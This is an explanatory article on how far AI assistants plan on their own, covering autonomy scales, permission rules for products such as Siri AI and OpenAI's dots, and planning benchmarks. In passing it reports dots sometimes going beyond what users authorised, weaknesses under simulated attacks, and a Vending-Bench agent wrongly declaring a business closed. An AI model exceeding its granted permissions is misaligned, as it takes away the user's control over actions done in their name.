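# Limits on high-level planning in AI assistants and the evidence that would justify lifting them

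## What is the difference between carrying out an action and planning?

An AI assistant is a product that does tasks for a user through connected apps, accounts or a browser. Examples include Siri, which Apple built into the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon's Alexa. For most of the history of these products, developers limited them to single actions that the user had specified, such as setting an alarm or adding a given meeting to a calendar. High-level planning starts with only a broad aim from the user, and involves choosing sub-goals, putting them in order and settling the trade-offs between them. Some newer assistants do part of this planning. According to AI Engineer's *Personal agents*, a reference page on assistant design, Google announced in August 2026 that users could hand scheduled work lasting days or weeks to a system called Spark. How much planning developers should hand over depends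 on what assistants should be allowed to do as well as what they can do, and people often confuse these two questions.

### From a meeting to a project

Suppose a user asks an assistant to make an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in room Gates 104. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), uses this request to show how developers score such software. The user has already made every decision, and the software has three blanks to fill (person, time, room). If it writes down 11:30, one of the three is wrong, and anybody can check this by comparing the result with the request.

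Now the user asks for a time next week that suits three people. The user still decides who meets, for how long and why, but the assistant picks one detail, the time. It reads three calendars, drops the slots that clash, ranks the rest and takes the best. AI Engineer distinguishes the kinds of statement that guide such a choice. "The meeting lasts 30 minutes" is a fact. A ban on overlaps is a hard constraint, which removes slots. A preference for afternoons only ranks the remaining slots, and an instruction to find a morning slot this once overrides that preference without erasing it. Given all this, the choice is nearly mechanical, and a poor one does little harm until the invitations go out.

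If no common slot exists, the user might ask the assistant to rearrange the week to make room. The assistant then has to decide whether to move the weekly one-to-one or the call with a supplier, and in what order to make the changes. The calendar doesn't show how important each meeting is, so the assistant has to guess or ask. Order matters because the moves depend on one another. If the assistant cancels Tuesday's meeting before a colleague has agreed to Thursday, and she declines, the user is worse off than at the start. Moving meetings is also a consequential action, meaning one that is costly or hard to undo or that affects other people.

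Finally, the user says that a project is late and asks the assistant to get it back on schedule. Here the assistant chooses the sub-goals. It might find out what is delaying the work, cut a feature, borrow an engineer or negotiate a new delivery date, and its plan may not involve a meeting at all. The test of success is also open, because a project is back on schedule when the team catches up but also, in a sense, when somebody changes the schedule. The user could have written down in advance how to recognise a good answer for the three-person meeting, but doing so for the late project would be a large part of the planning.

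The number of steps in a task is a poor guide to whether it involves planning. Copying a passport's details into a forty-field form takes many steps but doesn't involve choosing sub-goals.

### Fixed functions and model-driven loops

The older way of building an assistant works for the first request but not the last. Jurafsky and Martin describe it using frames, which are forms with named blanks, or slots. The software classifies the subject of a request (alarm clock, air travel, calendar), then the user's intent within that subject, and then extracts the words that fill the slots. "Wake me tomorrow at 6" becomes the alarm-clock subject, the set-alarm intent and a time. If a slot is still empty, the software asks the user a question, which until quite recently was pre-written in most commercial assistants. Once the slots are full, it runs the matching function. This design, which a travel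 system called GUS established in 1977, dominated industrial dialogue systems for more than thirty years.

*Create Intents, Utterances, and Slots*, Amazon's guide for Alexa developers, gives the example of an intent called PlanMyTrip, which a user can trigger by saying "plan a trip". The name is misleading, because the intent only fills in a form with five slots: the city of departure, the destination, the date, the means of travel and an activity. A developer can attach any code to the completed form, including a route-finder, but then the developer has set the procedure in advance. No intent matches the late project, and to add one a developer would have to decide in advance how to get every project back on schedule.

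In the newer design, a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, chooses the actions. Developers give it the user's goal and a list of tools with descriptions, such as tools for reading a calendar, searching the mail and sending a message. The model writes a call to one tool, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write the next call. The loop stops when the model judges that the goal is met and writes a final answer, or when the software hits a limit. A system that chooses and uses tools over several steps like this is called an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, compares two company definitions. OpenAI's mentions only the outcome, which is that tasks are accomplished independently on the user's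 behalf, while Anthropic's describes the mechanism, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

That mechanism makes planning possible. On the late project, a model might read the task list and find two jobs waiting for a supplier's drawing, then search the mail and discover that the drawing arrived on Friday and nobody passed it on. The next step is then to forward it. The model derived the sub-goal of looking for the drawing from the previous result, and no developer had listed it among the assistant's functions. In a fixed-function assistant, such a result can change what happens next only if a programmer foresaw it. Lassiter and Bent report the same objection to an earlier family of agents that ran purely on condition-and-response rules, namely that they could act only in situations their designers had fully considered beforehand.

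Using a language model does not by itself make a system a planner. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems in use at ExxonMobil, each with a supervising component that passes work to specialist sub-agents. The first receives requests such as "find and fix data gaps" and calls one sub-agent to locate the gap, another to diagnose the cause from job logs, and a third to launch the repair. The second sends an engineer's question about an oil well to whichever specialist fits. The ExxonMobil team rates the second system one level lower in capability because its supervisor follows an established workflow and does not break an open-ended goal into its own plan, which makes it closer to a much better version of the older systems that matched requests to actions.

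*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, uses a working test for the same property. A product passes if it can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself, starting from a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. This excludes the alarm clock, but it is a low bar for planning, since reading three people's calendars already takes three calls.

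### Who does the planning

Engineers graded the division of work between people and machines long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank, who drew up a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment in 1978. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaced the single scale with one for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic. A calendar assistant might read diaries and spot clashes on its own, propose a slot, and leave the user to send the invitation. The four functions do not include choosing the goal, so the scheme does not cover that part of the late project.

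*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a more recent scale with five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who plans | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user; the agent helps with pieces on request | Call on the agent, or approve what it suggests, before it acts |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both; either can draft, edit and delegate | Change the agent's work or take it over at any point |
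| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Request changes, usually without taking over directly |
| 4 | Approver | The agent, which shows its plan only for information | Clear obstacles and approve consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log and use an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the scale with a single request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the United States economy since 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level. At level 1, the user decides to read reports before looking for data, while the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries. At level 3, the agent drafts a research plan, and the user might tell it to hold off on the statistics until the research questions are ready. At level 4, the agent picks the datasets itself and interrupts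 only for something like a missing access key. At level 5, the agent returns a finished report. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the same agent can operate at any of these levels.

They leave open the harder question of where the boundary between short-term and long-term planning lies. At level 1 the user does the long-term planning, but the agent must still do some planning of its own. What the request leaves undecided is a better guide to the boundary than how far ahead the event is, since booking a dental appointment six months away is a single action, while reshuffling tomorrow morning can involve painful trade-offs. But it does not give a fixed line, because the task can change while the request stays the same. If the three calendars have no gap in common, searching for a common slot turns into rearranging the week, and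 an assistant limited to the search has to notice the change.

### Capability, autonomy and authority

Capability is what a system can do, and autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding or approving. Feng and colleagues give examples where one is high and the other low: a capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day.

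A third consideration is authority, meaning what the user or operator has authorised the assistant to do and by what means. An assistant may know that someone prefers afternoon meetings, but as AI Engineer points out, that knowledge doesn't give it permission to send an invitation. A request to arrange a meeting leaves it unclear which operations the user has allowed, because reading availability, preparing options, changing a calendar and writing to other people all have different consequences. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out rules under which an agent may have permission to take part in an action but still need human approval to go ahead with it.

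Authority over planning can also be divided. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) treats carrying out a task, breaking it down and initiating it as separate powers. A manager could let an assistant draft a recovery plan when asked, but forbid it to start one on its own when it notices a deadline slipping. Dividing these powers doesn't change whether an action can be undone. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action and its tools, so a human's approval doesn't make it possible to recall a bad email.

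ExxonMobil has applied these distinctions to two systems. Zheng and colleagues rate the data-repair system at the fourth of five capability levels but permit it only the third level of autonomy, under which a person watches the results and approves consequential actions, because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The oil-field system, which helps engineers who face about 20,000 field reports a year, has third-level capability but may only advise, because equipment of the wrong size cannot be removed from a well and there is no independent record to check the advice against. The company's own staff wrote the scheme and chose both cases. The cases are good evidence that a developer can hold a system below its ability, but they do not show which level is right, because the staff report no comparison with a looser or tighter setting.

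These sources also qualify the claim that autonomy is separate from capability, since developers can choose an agent's autonomy only within the limits of its capability. In the ExxonMobil scheme, capability sets a ceiling on permitted autonomy, which is sensible because nobody gains from authorising a system to run a workflow it cannot complete. Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy test that also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent's success rate reaches a threshold. The help needed at that point determines the autonomy level. Under this test, a better model could raise an agent's level even if its developers had not changed when it asks for user input.

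Different modes of one product can also have different levels. Staufer and colleagues found that a product's ordinary chat could be at level 1 while its research mode was at levels 3 to 5.

### Two kinds of threshold

People who call an assistant "good enough" to plan usually have in mind a reliability threshold, the success rate above which letting it act unasked is worth the risk. Old dialogue systems used a simple version of this. Jurafsky and Martin describe software that rejects a request when its confidence in having understood is low, asks "Is that correct?" when confidence is somewhat higher, includes the confirmation in its next question when confidence is higher still, and does not confirm at all above the top cut-off. The right cut-off depends on how bad a mistake is compared with an interruption, so a success rate that is high enough for adding a meeting may be far too low for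 cancelling someone else's.

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards, so high performance is a cause for concern. Feng and colleagues noted in 2025 that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind set such thresholds at the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously, such as AI research or earning revenue.

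The same gain in ability can cross both thresholds. If a new model is better at breaking a goal into steps and recovering when a step fails, it will rescue more late projects, which is a reason to require fewer approvals. But it may also complete the tasks that developers treat as warning signs, which is a reason to control more tightly what it does alone. Requiring a person's approval does not by itself remove this conflict. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that can earn money once a user clicks "approve" poses similar risks to one that needs no click.

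## What may assistants do without asking at the end of 2026?

In December 2026, the $20-a-month version of OpenAI's ChatGPT includes an assistant that can read a user's connected mail and calendar overnight, plan the steps of a project and carry out many of them on its own. It must get the user's approval before buying anything or permanently deleting data. Many people still think assistants can take only one action per request, which was mostly true of Apple's Siri until September 2026.

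### Siri's single commands

Siri accepted only one command at a time for most requests, according to *iOS 27 Siri Update Will Let Users Make Multiple Requests at Once*, a MacRumors article from shortly before the change. A user could ask for directions to a restaurant and then ask Siri to send them to a friend in a message, but couldn't ask for both in one sentence because the software could not parse a request with several parts. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, recalls relying on Siri for reminders, timers, music and messages while driving, and learning from its failures not to try much else.

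Apple announced a broader version in June 2024 that would use the user's messages and mail and act within and between apps. In March 2025 the company postponed these features, saying they would take longer than expected. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told its developer conference that June that the work "needed more time to reach our high quality bar". In interviews the same week he said Apple had built a first version, found that its architecture could not reach the quality customers expected, and moved to a second. Apple held back an ability it had shown in public because it was not reliable enough, and Federighi did not suggest that an assistant acting across apps was dangerous in itself. Any company with a late product has a motive to talk about high standards, and Federighi did not give the success rate Apple was aiming for.

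The new version, Siri AI, reached the public in mid-September 2026 as part of iOS 27, the iPhone's operating system. Users can put several tasks into one request. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, a guide to the June test version, a coordinating component can search an index of the user's mail, messages and calendar, and can consult a "toolbox" that identifies which app functions might answer the request. Siri AI can act in Apple's own apps and in outside developers' apps that support it. It can move a 2 p.m. meeting to Thursday, or give directions to the post office with a stop at a coffee shop on the way.

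The user has still specified these actions, even when there are two or three of them. MacRumors also lists help with planning a five-day trip to Lisbon, but groups it with general questions, such as one about a hardware shop's opening hours, rather than with actions in apps. A user who asks for this will presumably get an itinerary and then have to book the trip themselves.

Reviewers disagree about how good the new Siri is. Christoffel reports that David Pogue, a technology journalist, tried 125 different requests and came away impressed. That is a good test of breadth, but measuring reliability would require repeating the same requests many times. Viticci, in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, judges the underlying models to be well behind those of the leading American laboratories, and can't see Siri AI replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond a simple factual query. He also finds that it has very little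 in common with rival assistants that have memory and work on long tasks. He thinks its advantage is that it is built into the phone, where it can use personal information and native apps that competitors can't reach. MacRumors expected Apple to label the new abilities "Preview", as it had some earlier AI features, to signal that they were unfinished.

### The personal agents of autumn 2026

OpenAI announced its personal agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026, one day after it delayed a newer model over safety concerns (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI unveils ‘Dots’ AI agents just a day after delaying model*). Each dot has its own browser and cloud computer, and it can use the apps its owner has connected to ChatGPT. It can also delegate work to sub-agents (Mint, *OpenAI’s Dots can act on your behalf*). The user sets the goal and the boundaries, and the dot works out what to do next (TechRadar, *OpenAI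 launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*).

CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists traditional assistant jobs, such as scheduling meetings and arranging travel, among a dot's uses. But most of OpenAI's own examples are longer jobs. In one that Mint describes, a dot keeps a sales proposal up to date as the customer's requirements change, and builds a working demonstration for the user to review. Nobody can list the steps at the start, because they depend on what the customer asks for later. In another, from Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, a developer has a dot collect feedback from an app's users and write fixes and new features in response.

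Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Plus now includes Dots* reports OpenAI's explanation of how a dot differs from a recurring task. A recurring task reminds the user to check apartment listings every Friday, while a dot takes over the search and reports only when something matches. That example involves little planning, since the user still has to state the area, the budget and the policy on cats. It is closer to the meeting for three people than to the late project. In OpenAI's more ambitious example, the dot notices that the price of a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped by $300. It reads the shop's price-match policy, works out whether the purchase qualifies, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

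Google's Gemini Spark, Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude Duet compete with dots. Much like a dot, Muse can watch prices, flag calendar conflicts and keep working after the user closes the app. Tom's Guide prefers it for people who would rather reach their assistant through WhatsApp. Meta and OpenAI both promote their agents for routine chores and for projects that take weeks or months, according to Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you*.

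Access to dots widened quickly. At launch, private customers needed a Pro subscription, which started at $100 a month, and OpenAI did not offer dots to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. On 2 December it extended dots to the Plus plan and to users in those countries, according to its announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Large organisations began with a trial version that an administrator had to switch on. From 18 November they had dots by default unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's early-December help page *Getting started with your dot*. Over the same two months, the number of apps and services a dot could connect to rose from over 4,000 to over 10,000.

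The table compares Siri AI with a dot. It separates the work a user assigns to a dot from what the dot does on its own initiative, because OpenAI applies different rules to each.

| | Siri AI | Dot on assigned work | Dot working unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | One or more specified tasks | A goal and boundaries | Access to connected apps |
| What the software works out | Which app functions to use | The steps and what to delegate | What to read and what to report |
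| What needs approval | — | Purchases, use of saved logins, password changes, permanent deletion | Any action that follows from what it finds, if the usual rules require approval |
| What it cannot do | Act in apps without the necessary support | Use apps that the user has not connected or websites that the user has blocked | Send messages, change content in apps, or control a browser or computer |
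| Where people can get it | iPhone 15 Pro or later; at launch, not on iPhones in the EU, and not in China | ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise | The same plans |

The guide to Siri AI from MacRumors does not list which actions need the user's approval.

### When a dot has to ask

OpenAI calls the work a dot does unprompted "proactive research". According to the company's help page as of 30 September, quoted by the trade publication Search Engine Journal, a dot can read permitted sources and save private notes, but its research tools cannot directly message other people, change content in connected apps or control a browser or computer. Users can write Custom Rules that make a dot freer or more cautious in its other work, but these rules cannot lift the restrictions on proactive research. The restrictions therefore don't depend on the dot's judgement, and if it misreads an email during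 this research, it has no tool for sending a bad reply.

A dot's research can still lead to action later. Engadget describes a tester who had forgotten to bill a publication for an article. The dot noticed, prepared an invoice, asked for approval and then sent it. The ordinary rules for actions applied once it went beyond reading and taking notes. A mistaken note could also influence what a dot proposes the next day, so keeping research read-only does more to limit immediate damage than to prevent bad proposals.

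For assigned work, a dot starts with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask, which the user can adjust with Custom Rules. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before a dot acts. Requirements are firmer for changing a password or permanently deleting data, which Mint reports need the user's explicit consent.

Since 2 December a dot has also been able to sign in to websites with saved logins, once the user approves. OpenAI says that the model does not see the password if the login comes from the password manager 1Password. After that approval, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide from the security site Xcelcor. The guide also advises users to check which websites their dot may open.

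Purchases are controlled more closely. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service for Plus and Pro users in the United States, hides the card details from both the dot and the shop, and the user reviews every purchase. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* adds that Wallet requires a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. A dot can also make approved purchases with a card the user has saved on a shop's website, so the guide recommends a single spending rule that covers every payment method. It also suggests telling the dot that a budget is not permission to spend, since someone who sets a $100 limit for a coffee machine may only want to see the options.

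Each request for approval takes some of the user's attention, and OpenAI has tried to reduce the number. In December it said that dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. But it can be unclear how much a permission covers. If a user approves an email to a landlord, the dot might assume that the next reply is approved too. Tom's Guide advises users to state explicitly that approval of one message does not extend to later ones.

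OpenAI tested how dots behave when their authorisation changes partway through a series of tasks. Mint reports that OpenAI found some moderate cases of a dot going beyond what the user had authorised, but no severe ones and no data theft. Simulated attacks also showed room for improvement in how dots seek confirmation. OpenAI ran the evaluation and graded the severity itself, so the result is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, but it does suggest that dots sometimes break their permission rules.

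The user can pause a dot at any time, but Tom's Guide warns that they may have to stop scheduled tasks, and work the dot has passed to other OpenAI tools, one by one. Disconnecting an app prevents new access but doesn't erase what the dot has already remembered from it.

### What people hand over

Permission rules don't show what people ask agents to do. The largest early study of these requests looked at Comet, a web browser made by the search company Perplexity, with a built-in agent. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of anonymised interactions from July to October 2025. They picked out the requests in which the agent acted for the user and sorted them by topic and task.

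Productivity and workflow, together with learning and research, made up 57% of these requests. Ten of the 90 tasks in the classification accounted for 55% of requests, and two narrower categories, courses and shopping for goods, accounted for 22%. By purpose, 55% of requests were personal, 30% professional and 16% educational.

The sample leans heavily towards enthusiasts. Adoption and use of the agent were higher among people who got access to Comet early, people in richer and better-educated countries, and people in digital or knowledge-intensive work. Most of the researchers worked for Perplexity. It is also hard to tell from a request's topic who did the planning, because "shopping" covers both a request to buy a named kettle and a request to furnish a flat. The study is good evidence that early users wanted help with everyday work on the web, but it reveals little about how much discretion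 they were willing to give up.

### Where the limits now fall

The length of a task no longer determines whether an assistant may do it without asking. A dot can work for weeks on a sales proposal without asking about each revision, but it needs approval for a purchase that takes a few seconds. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a dot doing assigned work is closest to level 4, where the agent plans and the user approves consequential actions.

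OpenAI enforces some of its limits more strongly than others. During proactive research, the dot lacks the tools to act. A Wallet purchase does not go through until the user passes a biometric check. A Custom Rule written in ordinary language is more fragile, because the system has to recognise when it applies. Tom's Guide makes a similar point about privacy: telling a dot not to use certain information does not remove its access to that information.

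The limit on unprompted work lets a dot decide what needs attention, but not act on it. For example, a dot may decide that a bill looks wrong, but it can't use its research tools to complain to the company. This is cautious, since a user who hasn't asked for anything isn't watching for mistakes. It also makes the dot less useful, because a cheap fare may disappear before the user wakes up and approves it.

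The limit on setting goals is the least clearly defined of those that remain. OpenAI describes users as giving dots their goals, which seems accurate for large projects. But the tester's dot looked for unpaid work without being asked, and a dot can suggest a refund on the television unprompted. In those cases the dot proposes a small goal and the user accepts or rejects it, so the dot influences which goals the user decides on.

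## How well do current models make plans?

A dot that looks after a sales proposal for weeks is only as useful as its underlying model's plans. As of 2026, the best models plan well when all the rules are written down. They are worse at arranging trips for people who don't state all their needs, and probably worst at deciding what is worth doing. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and the results differ too much to give a single answer to whether AI can plan.

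### Puzzles with stated rules

The best-known tests use Blocksworld, a toy-block puzzle that AI researchers have worked with for decades. The planner has to reach a given arrangement by moving one block at a time, and it can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner puts B on C straight away, A is buried under two blocks. If it takes C off and puts A on B, it can't lift B to put it on C. It has to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Each half of the goal is easy, but doing either half too early blocks the other. Rearranging a week of meetings involves the same kind of conflict.

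Blocksworld is a central part of *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests that researchers at Arizona State University built to measure how well language models reason about actions and their effects. The standard set has 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. The puzzles aren't trivial for people. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an early study behind the benchmark, gives a preliminary human score of 70% on finding the shortest solution. A program can check whether every step is legal and whether the blocks end up in the right place, so scoring doesn't depend on human judgment.

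The benchmark also includes Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same puzzles with different names for the actions and objects. Conventional planning software works only from the rules, so the new names don't affect it. A model that relies on what it has read about stacking blocks loses that help.

In 2024, language models did much worse on puzzles disguised with new names. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, reported a best score of 59.3% on the ordinary puzzles and 4.3% on the disguised ones. They concluded that models were recalling approximate plans rather than working them out. They also argued that a language model can't be reasoning through a problem as it writes, because it takes the same time to produce each piece of text however hard the problem is. Asking the model to check its own work didn't help. In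 tests on a colouring puzzle, GPT-4 failed to recognise correct answers it had already found and replaced them with wrong ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues thought models could still be useful for planning. They proposed a loop in which the model suggests a plan and separate programs check it for broken rules. If the checkers find any, the model gets a list of them and tries again. Any plan that comes out of the loop obeys the rules given to the checkers, even if the model is unreliable. But the loop succeeds only if the model eventually suggests a plan that passes. Within 15 rounds, it raised the score to 82% on ordinary Blocksworld and 70% on a delivery puzzle, but only to about 10% on the disguised version of Blocksworld, because the model's suggestions there were so poor.

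They also accused enthusiasts for AI agents of confusing acting with planning. A model may be able to call a calendar or a search engine, but this doesn't show that a series of such calls will achieve anything.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first serious challenge to this position. It generates a long stretch of hidden reasoning before it answers. The Arizona State group tested a preview version within about a week. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% of those that used random strings for names. On 110 larger puzzles that needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. The group also altered 100 puzzles so that they had no solution. The model correctly identified 27 as unsolvable, but for 54 it gave a complete plan that could not work. Fast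 Downward, a conventional planner, solved every puzzle in the standard sets in about a quarter of a second each.

Those figures are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since extended to models from 2026, compares language models with conventional planners on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including deliveries, lifts and block stacking. Some problems had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools, and a program checked every plan. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems. The best conventional planner, a recent competition winner, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, solved none.

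With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems and GPT-5 solved 152. Gemini's written working shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains anyway, so memory may have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than before, out of 141, which is hard to explain if it was only recalling plans it had seen.

The theoretical argument has also weakened, because newer models can write more text when a problem is hard, even if each piece of text takes the same time to produce. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote out substantially more working on the disguised problems than on the ordinary ones.

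The claim that language models cannot plan unaided is no longer true of the best models on problems like these. There is still a good case for an outside checker, because a model can return an invalid plan that looks fine. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems. The conventional planner failed on even more, but any plan such a planner returns is guaranteed to be valid. Some models also gain a great deal from outside help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models translate each problem into a formal language and pass it to a conventional planner. GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld rose from 33.3% to 100%, while Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% with or without the planner.

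Outside help can also make results worse if the translation is wrong. On long versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini 3 Flash's score dropped from 76% to 68% when La Malfa and colleagues added the planner. A checker can only test the rules it is given. If an assistant rearranges someone's week, a simple program can check that nobody is in two meetings at once, but it can't check whether moving the supplier's call was a good idea unless somebody has specified how much that call matters.

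### Trips and meetings

Everyday plans also have rules, which come from what the user says, what any sensible person would assume and what is available. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on all three. An agent receives one of 1,225 requests for a trip of three, five or seven days, searches about four million records for flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, and writes an itinerary. The user might set a budget, ask for a particular cuisine or refuse to fly. The agent must also follow eight common-sense rules that the request doesn't mention, such as including a hotel and not repeating a restaurant.

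Scripts check each plan, which passes only if it satisfies every condition. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent conditions would meet all ten only about 60% of the time. This strict scoring is fair for an itinerary, since one missing booking, such as a hotel, can ruin a trip. GPT-4 passed on 0.6% of requests, and the other models tested passed on none. Kambhampati and colleagues found that adding automatic checkers multiplied the success rate by about six, even with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, though from a base of just 0.7%.

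*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) includes the flight connections, travel times or calendars in the request, so that a failure could not be due to a bad search. One of its three tasks is to schedule a meeting. In one example, Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour on Monday, as early as possible. Melissa is busy from 9:00 to 9:30 and again from 10:00, and Gerald is free until 10:30, so they should meet at 9:30. The other tasks are to visit as many friends as possible in one day across San Francisco, and to order a list of European cities to fit the available flights.

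Zheng and colleagues tried to give each scheduling and trip problem only one solution, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the stored solution. No model reached 50% on any of the three tasks. All five models scored below 5% on trips with ten cities. Asking the models to check and correct their trip plans lowered their scores, as Kambhampati and colleagues would have predicted.

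La Malfa and colleagues later ran the same tasks on newer models without any outside planner. The table compares their results with the best scores from 2024.

| Task | Best score in 2024 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 48.9% | 82.9% | 93.0% |
| Visiting friends in one day | 47.0% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Ordering cities on a trip | 34.8% | 5.3% | 98.4% |

GPT-5.4's 5.3% probably reflects how the test counts days more than how well the model plans. La Malfa and colleagues found that the stored answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, while OpenAI's models tended to count it only in the city of departure. In one published example, a traveller wants four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik on a 14-day trip. Those stays add up to 16 days, so the plan works only if the two travel days count twice. A careful planner could have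 worked this out from the numbers, but few travellers would describe their trip that way.

The other scores in the table are also less precise than they look. La Malfa and colleagues used 50 problems per task and had a smaller language model judge whether each answer matched the stored one. When they repeated the judging on the same answers, GPT-5.4's score for visiting friends varied by 12 percentage points. Some scheduling problems also had several valid answers. Even so, the improvement since 2024 is too large to be explained by the judging. A good model now usually gets the meeting for three people right.

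A model that can find a time when everyone is free may still plan badly for someone who hasn't said everything they need. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 800 travel requests in an invented but consistent world of flights, hotels, sights and hire cars. Many requests mention the kind of traveller, such as an elderly or disabled person or a family with children, without listing what that traveller needs. The scoring program checks whether the agent booked places that offer suitable facilities, using a fixed list for each type of traveller.

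The best of 15 models, GPT-5.6, produced a fully workable plan for 46.2% of the 533 requests that had a solution, and the median model did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 rarely invented a hotel or a flight. It also refused 97% of the impossible requests and gave the right reason, whereas o1-preview had mostly failed to notice when a block puzzle had no solution. Most of GPT-5.6's failures came from unstated needs, which it missed in 53.7% of the requests that involved them. Its next most common fault, leaving too little time to travel between places, affected 13.3%.

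These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a real assistant. The fixed lists are Qi and colleagues' own idea of what each kind of traveller needs, and a real traveller might want something else. The agents could search and submit a plan but could not ask the traveller questions, whereas a human travel agent would ask whether anyone uses a wheelchair. Qi and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Claude models, which were unavailable where they ran the experiment. The pattern is still informative, because failures to meet unstated needs were among the two most common failures for all 15 models.

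### Deciding what is worth doing

In all these tests, someone else has chosen the plan's goal, but with the late project the assistant has to decide much of the goal itself. Researchers study choices like these by giving an agent a broad aim and letting it work for a long time.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock and sets prices, while a second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business well in its best run. In its shortest run, it had an ordinary delivery problem and failed to stock the machine. Instead of finding out why it had no stock, it searched for a support team that did not exist and announced by email that the business had closed. When the simulation carried on, Claude complained about unauthorised fees.

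In *Project Vend*, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But it did not take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth about $15, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and lost money overall. In a second phase with newer models, the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited this partly to set procedures, such as making the agent check costs before it quoted a price, so the improvement came partly from leaving the agent fewer decisions.

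Newer agents still struggle with a larger version of this job. *AutoVend* (2026) puts agents in charge of a network of vending machines with a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple program that follows fixed rules for ordering stock. However, stock control suits fixed rules unusually well, and nobody has a comparable rule for rescuing a late project.

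Research is more like the late project, because choosing a promising approach is much of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found two teams who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

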